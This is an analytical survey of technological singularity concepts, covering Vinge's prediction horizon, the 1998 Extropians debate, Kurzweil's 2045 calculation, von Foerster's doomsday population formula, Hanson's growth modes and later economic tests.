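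Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be safe, but by the end of his list of proposals he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. He therefore preferred IA because it was easier and let humans take part, and he did not want less money for AI research.

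### The strong and weak claims about prediction

Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place what lay beyond it millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within our own solar system seemed to belong there. Other writers call the wall the prediction horizon.

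The claim that the singularity limits prediction can mean that people today can predict nothing about what comes after it (the strong version), or that they can predict some broad features but not the details (the weak version).

A club chess player facing the world champion knows who will win, but she can't foresee the moves that will beat her. If she could reliably work out the champion's moves, she could play them herself. Her position fits the weak claim exactly. But her forecast depends on knowing the rules and on the champion wanting to win. If the champion has secretly agreed to lose, the forecast will be wrong even if she has judged the difference in strength correctly. Anyone forecasting the behaviour of a superhuman mind likewise needs to know something about its aims, and people may not have that knowledge.

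Several critics tested the strong claim in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine it properly. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge answered each of the thirteen, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for More's branch of transhumanism.

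Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that people can predict what a superintelligence will be unable to do. Even a superintelligence would need more than four years to send a signal to the nearest star beyond the Sun. In 1982, physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Mathematicians have also proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently.

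Vinge had once suggested that any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the Singularity, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not. He also warned, in reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. That is true of all physics and isn't specific to the Singularity. The main weakness of these predictions is that they only rule things out. The light-speed limit, for example, doesn't help anyone predict what a superintelligence will do at lower speeds.

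Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, addressed the popular comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. An insect probably understands nothing, but its instincts contain a working model of the world. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive among us. Finney concluded that humans might predict some of what posthumans do without coming close to understanding them. The comparison also shows how such a model can fail. A moth at a porch light is following instincts that served moths well until people invented lamps, and it cannot tell from experience that they no longer work.

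Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish. He thought that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people have abstract thought and general languages for describing things they have never met. He saw no reason why people could not understand the nature of a much more capable mind, at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had only an intuition against this, and no "killer argument".

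Hanson's point counts more against the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible than against the claim that they would be unpredictable. The chess player can predict the result without understanding the champion's play, while meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead even though they understand the atmosphere well. So even if posthumans explained everything to us afterwards, we might still not have been able to predict it.

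Bostrom pointed out that the strong claim would make planning pointless. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know whether an action today will make that world better or worse. Yet Vinge urges people in his essay to try to make it better, which makes sense only under the weak claim. He compares the Singularity to an avalanche that humans will set off, and he thinks they have some freedom to choose how it starts.

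Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that its creators would determine its values, so anyone forecasting the later world should ask what those creators would want. This assumes that they succeed in giving it the values they intend. Bostrom mentioned that they might make a serious mistake, but he reasoned mostly about what would happen if they didn't. Even then, he admitted, it might be hard to work out which arrangement of the universe would best satisfy a given value.

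Vinge settled on an intermediate position, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's. The mind would make its decisions with the help of vast unconscious processes, much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

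The restated claim is better than either extreme. The strong claim fails on the cases above, and the weak one is nearly empty because nobody in 1900 could have predicted the details of 2000 either. Vinge's version, that the next change will be harder to understand in a way that earlier ones were not, could at least be false. Hanson thought it was, because he saw no abrupt limit to prediction ahead, only the usual gradual increase in uncertainty about the more distant future.

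According to *Vernor Vinge*, Brand's summary of a later talk, Vinge still considered a Singularity the most likely outcome of the next few decades and still used the stronger word, "unknowable", for the other side of it.

### Disputes about the word

Bostrom divided Vinge's idea into three claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict the results. He then asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand one another. Vinge answered that rapid progress is a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which leaves speed out of the definition.

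Peter McCluskey, another commentator, disliked the word because it encouraged people to expect a vertical leap, and he proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He had wanted an image for a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. This is much milder than the essay's wording, which described people discarding their models.

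Damien Sullivan argued on the mailing list that, as far as superhuman beings go, the Singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but a company can build one. Its chief executive is an ordinary human whose decisions draw on far more thinking than one mind could do. Vinge recalled a man at an AI conference in 1982 who said that a gentle version of the Singularity had taken place centuries ago. Sullivan and Vinge could agree on every fact about Boeing and still disagree about this, because Vinge's definition doesn't settle whether a group of people can count as an entity with greater than human intelligence. This ambiguity is awkward for Vinge because one of his four routes to such intelligence involves a network that includes its users.

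Mike Lorrey, also on the list, thought of the singularity as a horizon. As people become more intelligent they can see further ahead, so the horizon recedes and they never reach it. In a post reprinted by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would be right to see it that way. He kept the term "singularity" for two reasons. First, he expected a change on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, far larger than the technological horizons people had crossed before. Second, he doubted that the person would remain the same, as a traveller who crosses a horizon does. He wrote that a child in a sense contains the embryo it came from, but nobody would describe that change as the embryo reaching a new horizon.

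In Lorrey's view, the singularity cannot have a single date because it would lie at a different distance for each observer. Vinge's view allows a date, but only from the perspective of unenhanced humans.

Hanson had hoped to avoid this kind of argument by asking about Vinge's concept specifically, so that the word "Singularity" would not become "all things to all people". In the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was not the inventor of the Singularity but "the person who noticed it", so the discussion should be about the real event on Earth. In the same thread, Hanson (1998) quotes Yudkowsky as thinking that Vinge's version was correct but needed a specific model, with assumptions that others could challenge.

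On September 16, after Vinge had again reduced his position to two points, Hanson conceded: "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge's dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast the changes would follow were not part of the concept. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge had also claimed that the changes would be less understandable. But Hanson was right that someone could accept both of Vinge's points and reject his whole timetable.

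### Disputes about the forecast

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, focused mainly on the timetable. He accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He also thought that most thoughtful people would accept that almost any transformation was possible if their descendants had a billion years to work on it. Vinge's view was radical because Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

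Hanson took Vinge's simulation argument to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Finney replied that computers might have to reach some threshold before they made a difference, and that the world's computing power was perhaps still too small. If it eventually exceeded human brainpower a millionfold, and programs solved problems as well as people, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson answered that at its existing growth rate, computing power would double about every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. An economy that kept pace would grow 32-fold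 in a decade. Most people would consider that a revolution, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than they seemed to.

Hanson also wanted to know how strongly progress depends on processor speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec soon worked through some possibilities, which Sandberg describes in More and Vita-More. In the simplest model, computer speed is eˣ, where x is the world's stock of knowledge, so equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by the same factor. If a constant number of unaided humans add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and make discoveries at a rate proportional to their speed, then dx/dt = eˣ. The solution is x = −log(t₀ − t), so speed is 1/(t₀ − t), which has a finite-time singularity at t₀.

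Moravec thought the assumption about speed was far too optimistic, but several more modest versions also reached infinity at a definite date. Versions with only slightly less feedback grew extremely fast but stayed finite. Vinge's analogy with evolution gives no basis for choosing between these two outcomes.

Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow easily from human-level AI. Humans already have that level of intelligence, and they have not yet worked out how to make themselves much cleverer. Even if a superintelligence did appear suddenly, it would need money, cooperation and experimental results before it could change much. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible. He expected a "surge" and thought that great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Yudkowsky, by contrast, put the interval between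 the first AI with superhuman scientific ability and the Singularity at between an hour and a year.

Vinge agreed with Yudkowsky about the likely speed of the transition but hoped More was right, because a slow one would be much safer. He feared a sudden transition during an arms race in which two states were each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. Hanson (1998) did not rule out explosive growth either. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used economic history to suggest that the world might enter a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.

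Vinge was less certain about the Singularity than his reputation suggests. On September 15, 1998, he ranked the possibilities and put a very sudden takeoff from a network of many small processors first. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification, which he had called the easier road five years earlier, tied for third with a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

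Vinge also described how a failure to reach the singularity would look. A rule he jokingly named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" states that the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. If the rule held, exponential improvement in computers would bring only steady improvement in what they can do. Vinge did not claim that it was true, but it closely resembles the pattern that Thorstad later cited from chess, Go and weather forecasting.

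Vinge thought the sign to watch for was a change in how people made software. If engineers still specified every step, he would bet on Murphy. If the most powerful systems came from looser methods resembling biology, and people began to describe them in animal terms, the Singularity was probably on its way. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, since engineers train them on data and often cannot explain how they reach an answer. Vinge had not considered that both signs might appear together, with software that people train more than write and performance that still rises only with the logarithm of computing power.

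## Accelerating technology and the merger of humans with machines

Vinge feared that computers might become faster without ever becoming much more intelligent. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition and musical synthesisers, treats the increase in computer speed as one case of a pattern that he finds throughout the history of life. He uses this pattern to define the singularity and predict when it will happen.

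### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies the word "evolution" to technology as well as to living things. In both, each stage produces better methods, which help create the next stage. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Progress therefore speeds up, and its "returns", such as the speed or cost-effectiveness of computers, grow exponentially. Success also attracts money, so the rate of exponential growth also rises.

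Progress with any one method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. According to Kurzweil, the overall trend continues because a new method, or "paradigm", then replaces the old one. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected chip makers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the next paradigm.

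According to Kurzweil, the power of information technology doubles about every year, while the general rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The first claim can be checked against the prices and speeds of real machines, but checking the second requires a unit of progress, and none exists. Kurzweil counts years of progress "at today's rate" and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 of them. This figure applies to each whole decade the rate reached only at its end. If the rate rises continuously, the total is just under 15,000, which is still enormous but hard to interpret without a defined unit.

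### Six epochs and a changing definition

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides history by where information is stored. In the first epoch it is in the structure of atoms and molecules, in the second in DNA, in the third in the neural patterns of brains, and in the fourth in the designs of hardware and software. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, the merger of technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up", as intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter and energy to perform computation. The first four epochs classify the past, and one could accept them without expecting a fifth.

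In the same chapter, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Two pages later he calls it "the culmination of the merger" of biological thought with technology, after which nobody will be able to distinguish human from machine. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls the merger "just the precursor" and says the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow.

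Even if nobody merged with machines, the machines might improve too fast for people to follow, or people might merge with machines that improve at a pace they can follow. Kurzweil doesn't discuss such cases because he expects these changes to happen together. He argues that progress can keep speeding up because enhanced scientists who were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster would do a century's work in an hour.

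Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about what people can know in advance. He writes that when he finished his first book, in the 1980s, he too found it difficult to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. After thinking about it for twenty years, he decided that humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. He also insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human, which is closer to Huxley's "man remaining man" than to More's posthumans.

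In his 2005 book, Kurzweil quantifies his definition of the singularity. He sets the date at 2045, when he predicts that the machine intelligence created in one year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

By 2024 the emphasis had moved to the individual mind. The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes a world in which, by 2045, people can connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". The description ends, "This is the Singularity". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a sentence of Kurzweil's that falls between the 2005 and 2024 versions, in which we multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence we have created. The figure is the same as in 2005, but Kurzweil already applies it to enlarged human minds.

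The 2005 book already included merging with machines, but its test for the singularity differs from the 2024 test. Someone could apply the 2005 test using chip sales and an estimate of the brain's capacity, even if nobody had an implant. The 2024 test requires a working link between brains and computers, so a world with many superhuman machines but no such link would pass only the 2005 test. The later forecast is also smaller, though the date is still 2045. It predicts a millionfold increase, whereas dividing the machines of the 2005 forecast equally among ten billion people would give each person a billion brains' worth, a thousand times more.

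It is not clear how many people must be connected. Being "able to" connect could mean that one volunteer in a hospital has done it or that most of humanity has.

### The calculation behind 2045

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for the date from his 2005 book. The table sets out the steps, with capacity in calculations per second.

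| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ | Estimate; some others are 100 times lower |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | One brain times ten billion people (there were about 6.5 billion in 2005) |
| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | Extrapolation |
| Yearly spending on computation by 2030 | $10¹² | Assumption, from over $10¹¹ in 2005 |
| New capacity per year in the early 2030s | 10²⁶ | Arithmetic: 10⁹ purchases of $1,000, each worth 10¹⁷ |
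| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | Extrapolation |
| New capacity per year in the mid-2040s | 10³⁵ | Arithmetic, with spending still at $10¹² |
| Machines made in a year compared with all human brains | 10⁹ | Arithmetic |
| Ratio that counts as the Singularity | 10⁹ | Kurzweil's judgement |

The brain estimate matters least of the inputs, although it seems the most uncertain. As Kurzweil himself points out, if matching the brain took a hundred times more computation than estimated, machines would need fewer than seven further doublings in computing power.

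The growth rate matters much more. Between the early 2030s and 2045, the computation that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶. That is thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every five and a half months. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2005, the rise would take thirty years, and the Singularity would be delayed until the 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the growth rate itself continuing to rise. In 2001, Kurzweil projected slightly slower growth and expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of the whole human race around 2049.

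The last row of the table is the weak point. By this calculation, the machines built each year in the early 2030s already equal all of humanity's brains. Kurzweil doesn't count that as the Singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough. AI Impacts asks why that expansion wouldn't be enough, and why a billionfold ratio would be. The billionfold ratio might work as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is a poor way to estimate when. With a thousandfold ratio and the same average pace, the date would be about nine years earlier.

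AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all existing human brains. This probably matters little, since computers last only a few years. Software is a larger problem. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects engineers to learn the rest from the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, so he expected working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing collecting data with understanding it. Even with the right software, a billion times more computation would produce a billion times more intelligence only if intelligence grew in proportion to computation, and Thorstad's examples, from chess to weather forecasting, suggest that it doesn't.

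### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

An exponential growth curve has no special point that would single out 2045. Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant, so x grows at a rate proportional to its size. The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value. Waiting for one doubling changes the numbers in the same way as halving the unit of measurement, so the curve from today onwards differs only in scale from the curve starting at any earlier date.

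In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no actual knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the range plotted. If a quantity doubles every year, its graph seems to take off around year seven when plotted over ten years, but around year seventeen when plotted over twenty. Kurzweil does accept that the break in history will exist only from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans, so his singularity depends partly on the observer, as Lorrey's horizon did.

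Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date follows a slightly different equation, dx/dt = kx¹⁺ᵃ, with a greater than zero. The percentage growth rate then rises as x rises. The solution is x = (x₀⁻ᵃ − akt)^(−1/a). x becomes infinite at t = 1/(akx₀ᵃ), when the expression in brackets reaches zero.

Suppose that x starts at 1 and k is 0.02 per year. With a = 0, x doubles about every 35 years forever. With a = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so x reaches infinity after 50 years. With a = 0.1, the first doubling takes 33.5 years, so the curve would be hard to tell from an exponential using a few decades of rough data, yet x reaches infinity after 500 years.

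Kurzweil's simplest model is the borderline case, a = 0. It makes the speed of computers proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, and has that knowledge grow at a rate proportional to the speed. He calls the assumption conservative, since real innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If speed rose even slightly faster than knowledge, say as its 1.1th power, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec's first model, in which speed was an exponential function of knowledge, also did so. Whether Kurzweil's model has a singularity in the mathematical sense therefore depends on his conservative assumption.

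He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which gives a "double exponential", an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. It climbs ferociously and still has a finite value at every date. (The formula that he prints for it is wrong. It works out to an exponent of t², which grows more slowly, but the curve that he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

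In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, the historian Michael Bess objects that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if extended. Kurzweil expected twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years after 2000 and the same again in the next seven. If each interval were half the one before, they would total 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly and their sum has no limit, so progress would not become infinite on any date. Bess still has a point, because by 2100 a single day would bring nearly three years of progress at the pace of 2000.

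*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how exponential growth could turn into growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. While humans do the engineering, their intelligence stays constant and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches human intelligence, it takes over the engineering, and its growth rate then rises with its own level (the case a = 1). If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every eighteen months, it reaches the human level after ten years and infinity about two years later.

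Kendiukhov presents these figures only as an illustration. They use processor performance as the measure of intelligence, and the result depends on how much a more intelligent engineer speeds up the work. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, intelligence follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's and never becomes infinite.

### The population that was due to become infinite in November 2026

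In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a population formula of this kind in *Science*. The paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", gave the date on which the formula reached infinity.

Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that larger human populations could grow faster, because people communicate and can form a stronger coalition against nature. Among most other animals, crowding slows growth because more animals compete for the same food. They fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the year. The formula missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the equation behind it as dN/dt = aN¹⁺ᵏ, with k close to 1.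 Growth is thus roughly proportional to the square of the population, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining until 2026.87.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 7 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2025 | 2 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

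In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion. Choosing a Friday the thirteenth was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, but the historical figures did show accelerating growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within thirty years from the estimates available to him.

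For a while, world population ran ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby reported this in a 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the same for 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, dates the population's departure from the formula to around 2000. The growth rate had begun to fall some thirty years before the change was visible in the total. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000, when the formula required 3.7%. Kendiukhov therefore dates the end of the trend to around 1970.

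The same web page attributes the model's failure to its omission of finite resources. A finite planet does limit population, but growth slowed while food production per person was rising, because birth rates fell. They fell as fewer children died, women got more schooling and contraception spread, and they fell furthest in rich countries with plenty to eat. Von Foerster's equation assumes that whatever makes people more capable also makes them more numerous. That held for most of history, until people began to use their growing wealth for things other than larger families.

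### Hanson's jumps in economic growth

Robin Hanson describes the same long history as periods of steady exponential growth separated by a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a series of exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, 900 years in the farming era, and 15 years in the industrial era. He calls each jump a singularity. The next one would raise growth as far above the industrial rate as industry raised it above the farming rate.

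The first jump multiplied the growth rate by nearly 300 and the second by 60. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Even if it took three months to double, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. It would never become infinite, because growth within each era is exponential.

Hanson's threshold is useful because statistical offices could recognise it from ordinary output figures. It does not specify a cause, though he thinks a likely one is the emulation of human brains on computers. These emulations would have to be cheap to copy, but not necessarily cleverer than people, so a singularity in his sense could happen without superintelligence. Conversely, chip makers could reach Kurzweil's billionfold ratio while the economy kept doubling every fifteen years, if nobody found good uses for the chips.

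Hanson generalises from only two jumps, and his estimates for early periods rest mainly on guesses about population because nobody has real output figures for the Stone Age. A smooth curve like von Foerster's fits the distant past about equally well. The years since 1970 fit Hanson's account better, because he expects growth to stay steady until the next jump. But if growth does stay steady until then, growth figures cannot be used to predict the jump.

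### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, supplied some of Kurzweil's data but rejected his conclusion. He argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long. Real growth is more often logistic, following dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M), where M is a ceiling. Such a quantity is only 1% below the exponential it seemed to follow when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%. With noisy data, the ceiling would be undetectable until most of the doublings had already happened. In Modis's view, a process that has reached what Kurzweil calls the knee can grow about another hundredfold before it reaches its ceiling.

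Kurzweil had anticipated much of this. He agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and cites the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He argues that technology differs because it draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded": the tools that each stage provides for the next, and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He expects matter and energy to set a limit eventually, but not for a couple of centuries.

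The history of computing partly supports Kurzweil, since it passed through five paradigms without stalling. But a chain of S-curves can flatten if each new paradigm brings a smaller gain than the last or takes longer to arrive. The law of accelerating returns describes what happened when a new paradigm replaced an old one, but it includes no mechanism that guarantees a replacement. Modis cannot say where the ceiling is, and a high enough ceiling would not affect Kurzweil's forecast for this century.

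The choice of milestones is a more damaging problem. To show that acceleration goes back to the beginning of life, Kurzweil plots major events in biology and technology. Each point shows how long ago an event happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. He denies picking the events to fit. Fifteen lists from different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. Modis, who compiled two of the fifteen, had also merged the events in the other thirteen into 28 "canonical milestones", which fall along a similar line.

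The fifteen lists rebut the charge that Kurzweil's own selection was eccentric, but not the charge that everybody remembers recent events better. On his chart, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, which was nearly four billion years ago. The World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer, which was then about thirty years old at the time of the chart. In both cases, the later event falls roughly halfway between the earlier one and the present. If every event halved the remaining time in this way, infinitely many would occur before the present. Taken literally, the line therefore shows finite-time growth with a singularity in 2005, the year Kurzweil published it.

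An author in 1905 who ranked the railway, the telegraph and the telephone among the great events of all time would probably have drawn a similar line leading to 1905. The fifteen lists all come from about the same time, so their agreement can't remove a bias they share. Kurzweil's measured trends, such as the price of computation, don't have this defect. Modis instead fitted a logistic curve to the milestones. On that curve, the present is near the period of fastest change, and future milestones will come further apart.

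### Economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used national accounts to look for signs that cheap computation was about to accelerate the whole economy. He argued that if people readily replaced other goods with information goods, or firms could replace workers with computers, the fast-improving part of the economy would take over and growth would rise towards its pace. Otherwise, the slower-improving parts would come to dominate, because people would still need housing, dental care and food even if computers became a thousand times cheaper.

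Nordhaus derived seven tests from this, and five were negative. For example, productivity growth had not sped up, and the stock of capital had not begun to grow much faster than output. In the two positive tests, the share of income going to owners of capital was rising, as was the share of information technology within capital. When he extended those trends, they reached the crossing point only after about a century. Kendiukhov summarises the results as showing that the singularity is not near, and adds that Nordhaus did not distinguish between growth that reaches infinity at a finite date and growth that never does.

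The results count against Kurzweil's statement in 2005 that the explosive stage was just beginning, at least if it was supposed to show up in the economy. They are weaker evidence against Hanson, because an economist who ran similar tests on England in 1700 would have seen little sign of the industrial revolution. Past trends can't settle the matter in Kendiukhov's model either, because as long as humans do the engineering, today's growth rate fits any assumption about what will happen after machines take over. He suggests watching for growth that begins to rise above a straight line on a logarithmic chart, since he reasons that the handover would be gradual.

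More recent work on growth has returned to von Foerster's loop. In many economic models, more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the world to support more people. Kendiukhov cites a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which this interaction produces a finite-time singularity, though no single factor would do so alone. The loop ended when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more AI workers as easily as on more machines. If doubling both workers and equipment is enough to double output, and the extra workers also find better methods, then output more than doubles, and a in the equation above is greater than zero.

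Erdil and Besiroglu found growth about ten times faster than today's plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they did not think high confidence was justified. They examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive.

By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the savings on each. His estimate covers tools like those of 2024 and the minority of tasks that firms could profitably hand over to them within a decade, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu considered machines that can do nearly all tasks. The two estimates differ less in their economics than in their assumptions about how much work AI will be able to take over, and how soon.

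## How the definitions sort the same imagined futures

If the world economy began doubling every three months without any mind becoming more intelligent than today's best, Hanson would call it a singularity and Vinge would not, even if they agreed on all the facts. Several writers have tried to distinguish the word's meanings, and most have found about three.

### Three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

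| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the present | Only a mind at least as intelligent can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
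| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds more intelligent than any human can use their intelligence to improve themselves further | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, so intelligence surges to a superhuman level before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another. Technological progress can speed up, produce minds greater than ours, and then speed up further because those minds do the research. The strong claims, however, tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster is guessing what superhuman minds will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out, and is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the old pace after much faster minds take over the work.

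The strong event-horizon claim also conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because anyone who expects intelligence to surge far past the human level has already predicted something about life after the singularity. The strong event-horizon claim is closer to Vinge's 1993 essay than to the milder position he took in 1998.

The condition "more than one" works as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If a hundred improvements each lead to 1.1 others on average, and this rate holds, the tenth round after them contains about 260 improvements. If each leads to only 0.9 others, the tenth round contains about 35, and the process is dying out.

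Yudkowsky dismisses most other definitions. An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objects that this isn't a school of thought because it has no premises and no conclusion. It is fair to expect both from a theory, but someone who only wants to know whether the singularity has happened needs a test, and a definition alone can provide one.

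### Nine meanings and their models

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lists nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and treats Yudkowsky's three as the main groups. The others include the arrival of superintelligence by any means, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis that an increasingly interconnected society brings on itself. He also lists growth that becomes infinite, which few if any people find plausible.

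The list also includes the Extropian definition, so "singularity" refers both to runaway acceleration and to the moment when acceleration ends. One author whom Sandberg cites fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925, which means that physics passed its singularity, in the Extropian sense, about a century ago.

Each definition also leaves open how far the event reaches and how long it takes. One machine or small group might pull ahead of everyone else, or the whole economy might change together. The change might happen at computer speed or over historical periods.

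One of the models Sandberg reviews, the "linear takeover", requires no acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Suppose machines start from zero and gain one point a year on a scale where all humans fall between 95 and 105. They would score below every human for 95 years, then overtake everyone in the next ten. People would experience a sudden break even though the machines had improved at the same rate throughout.

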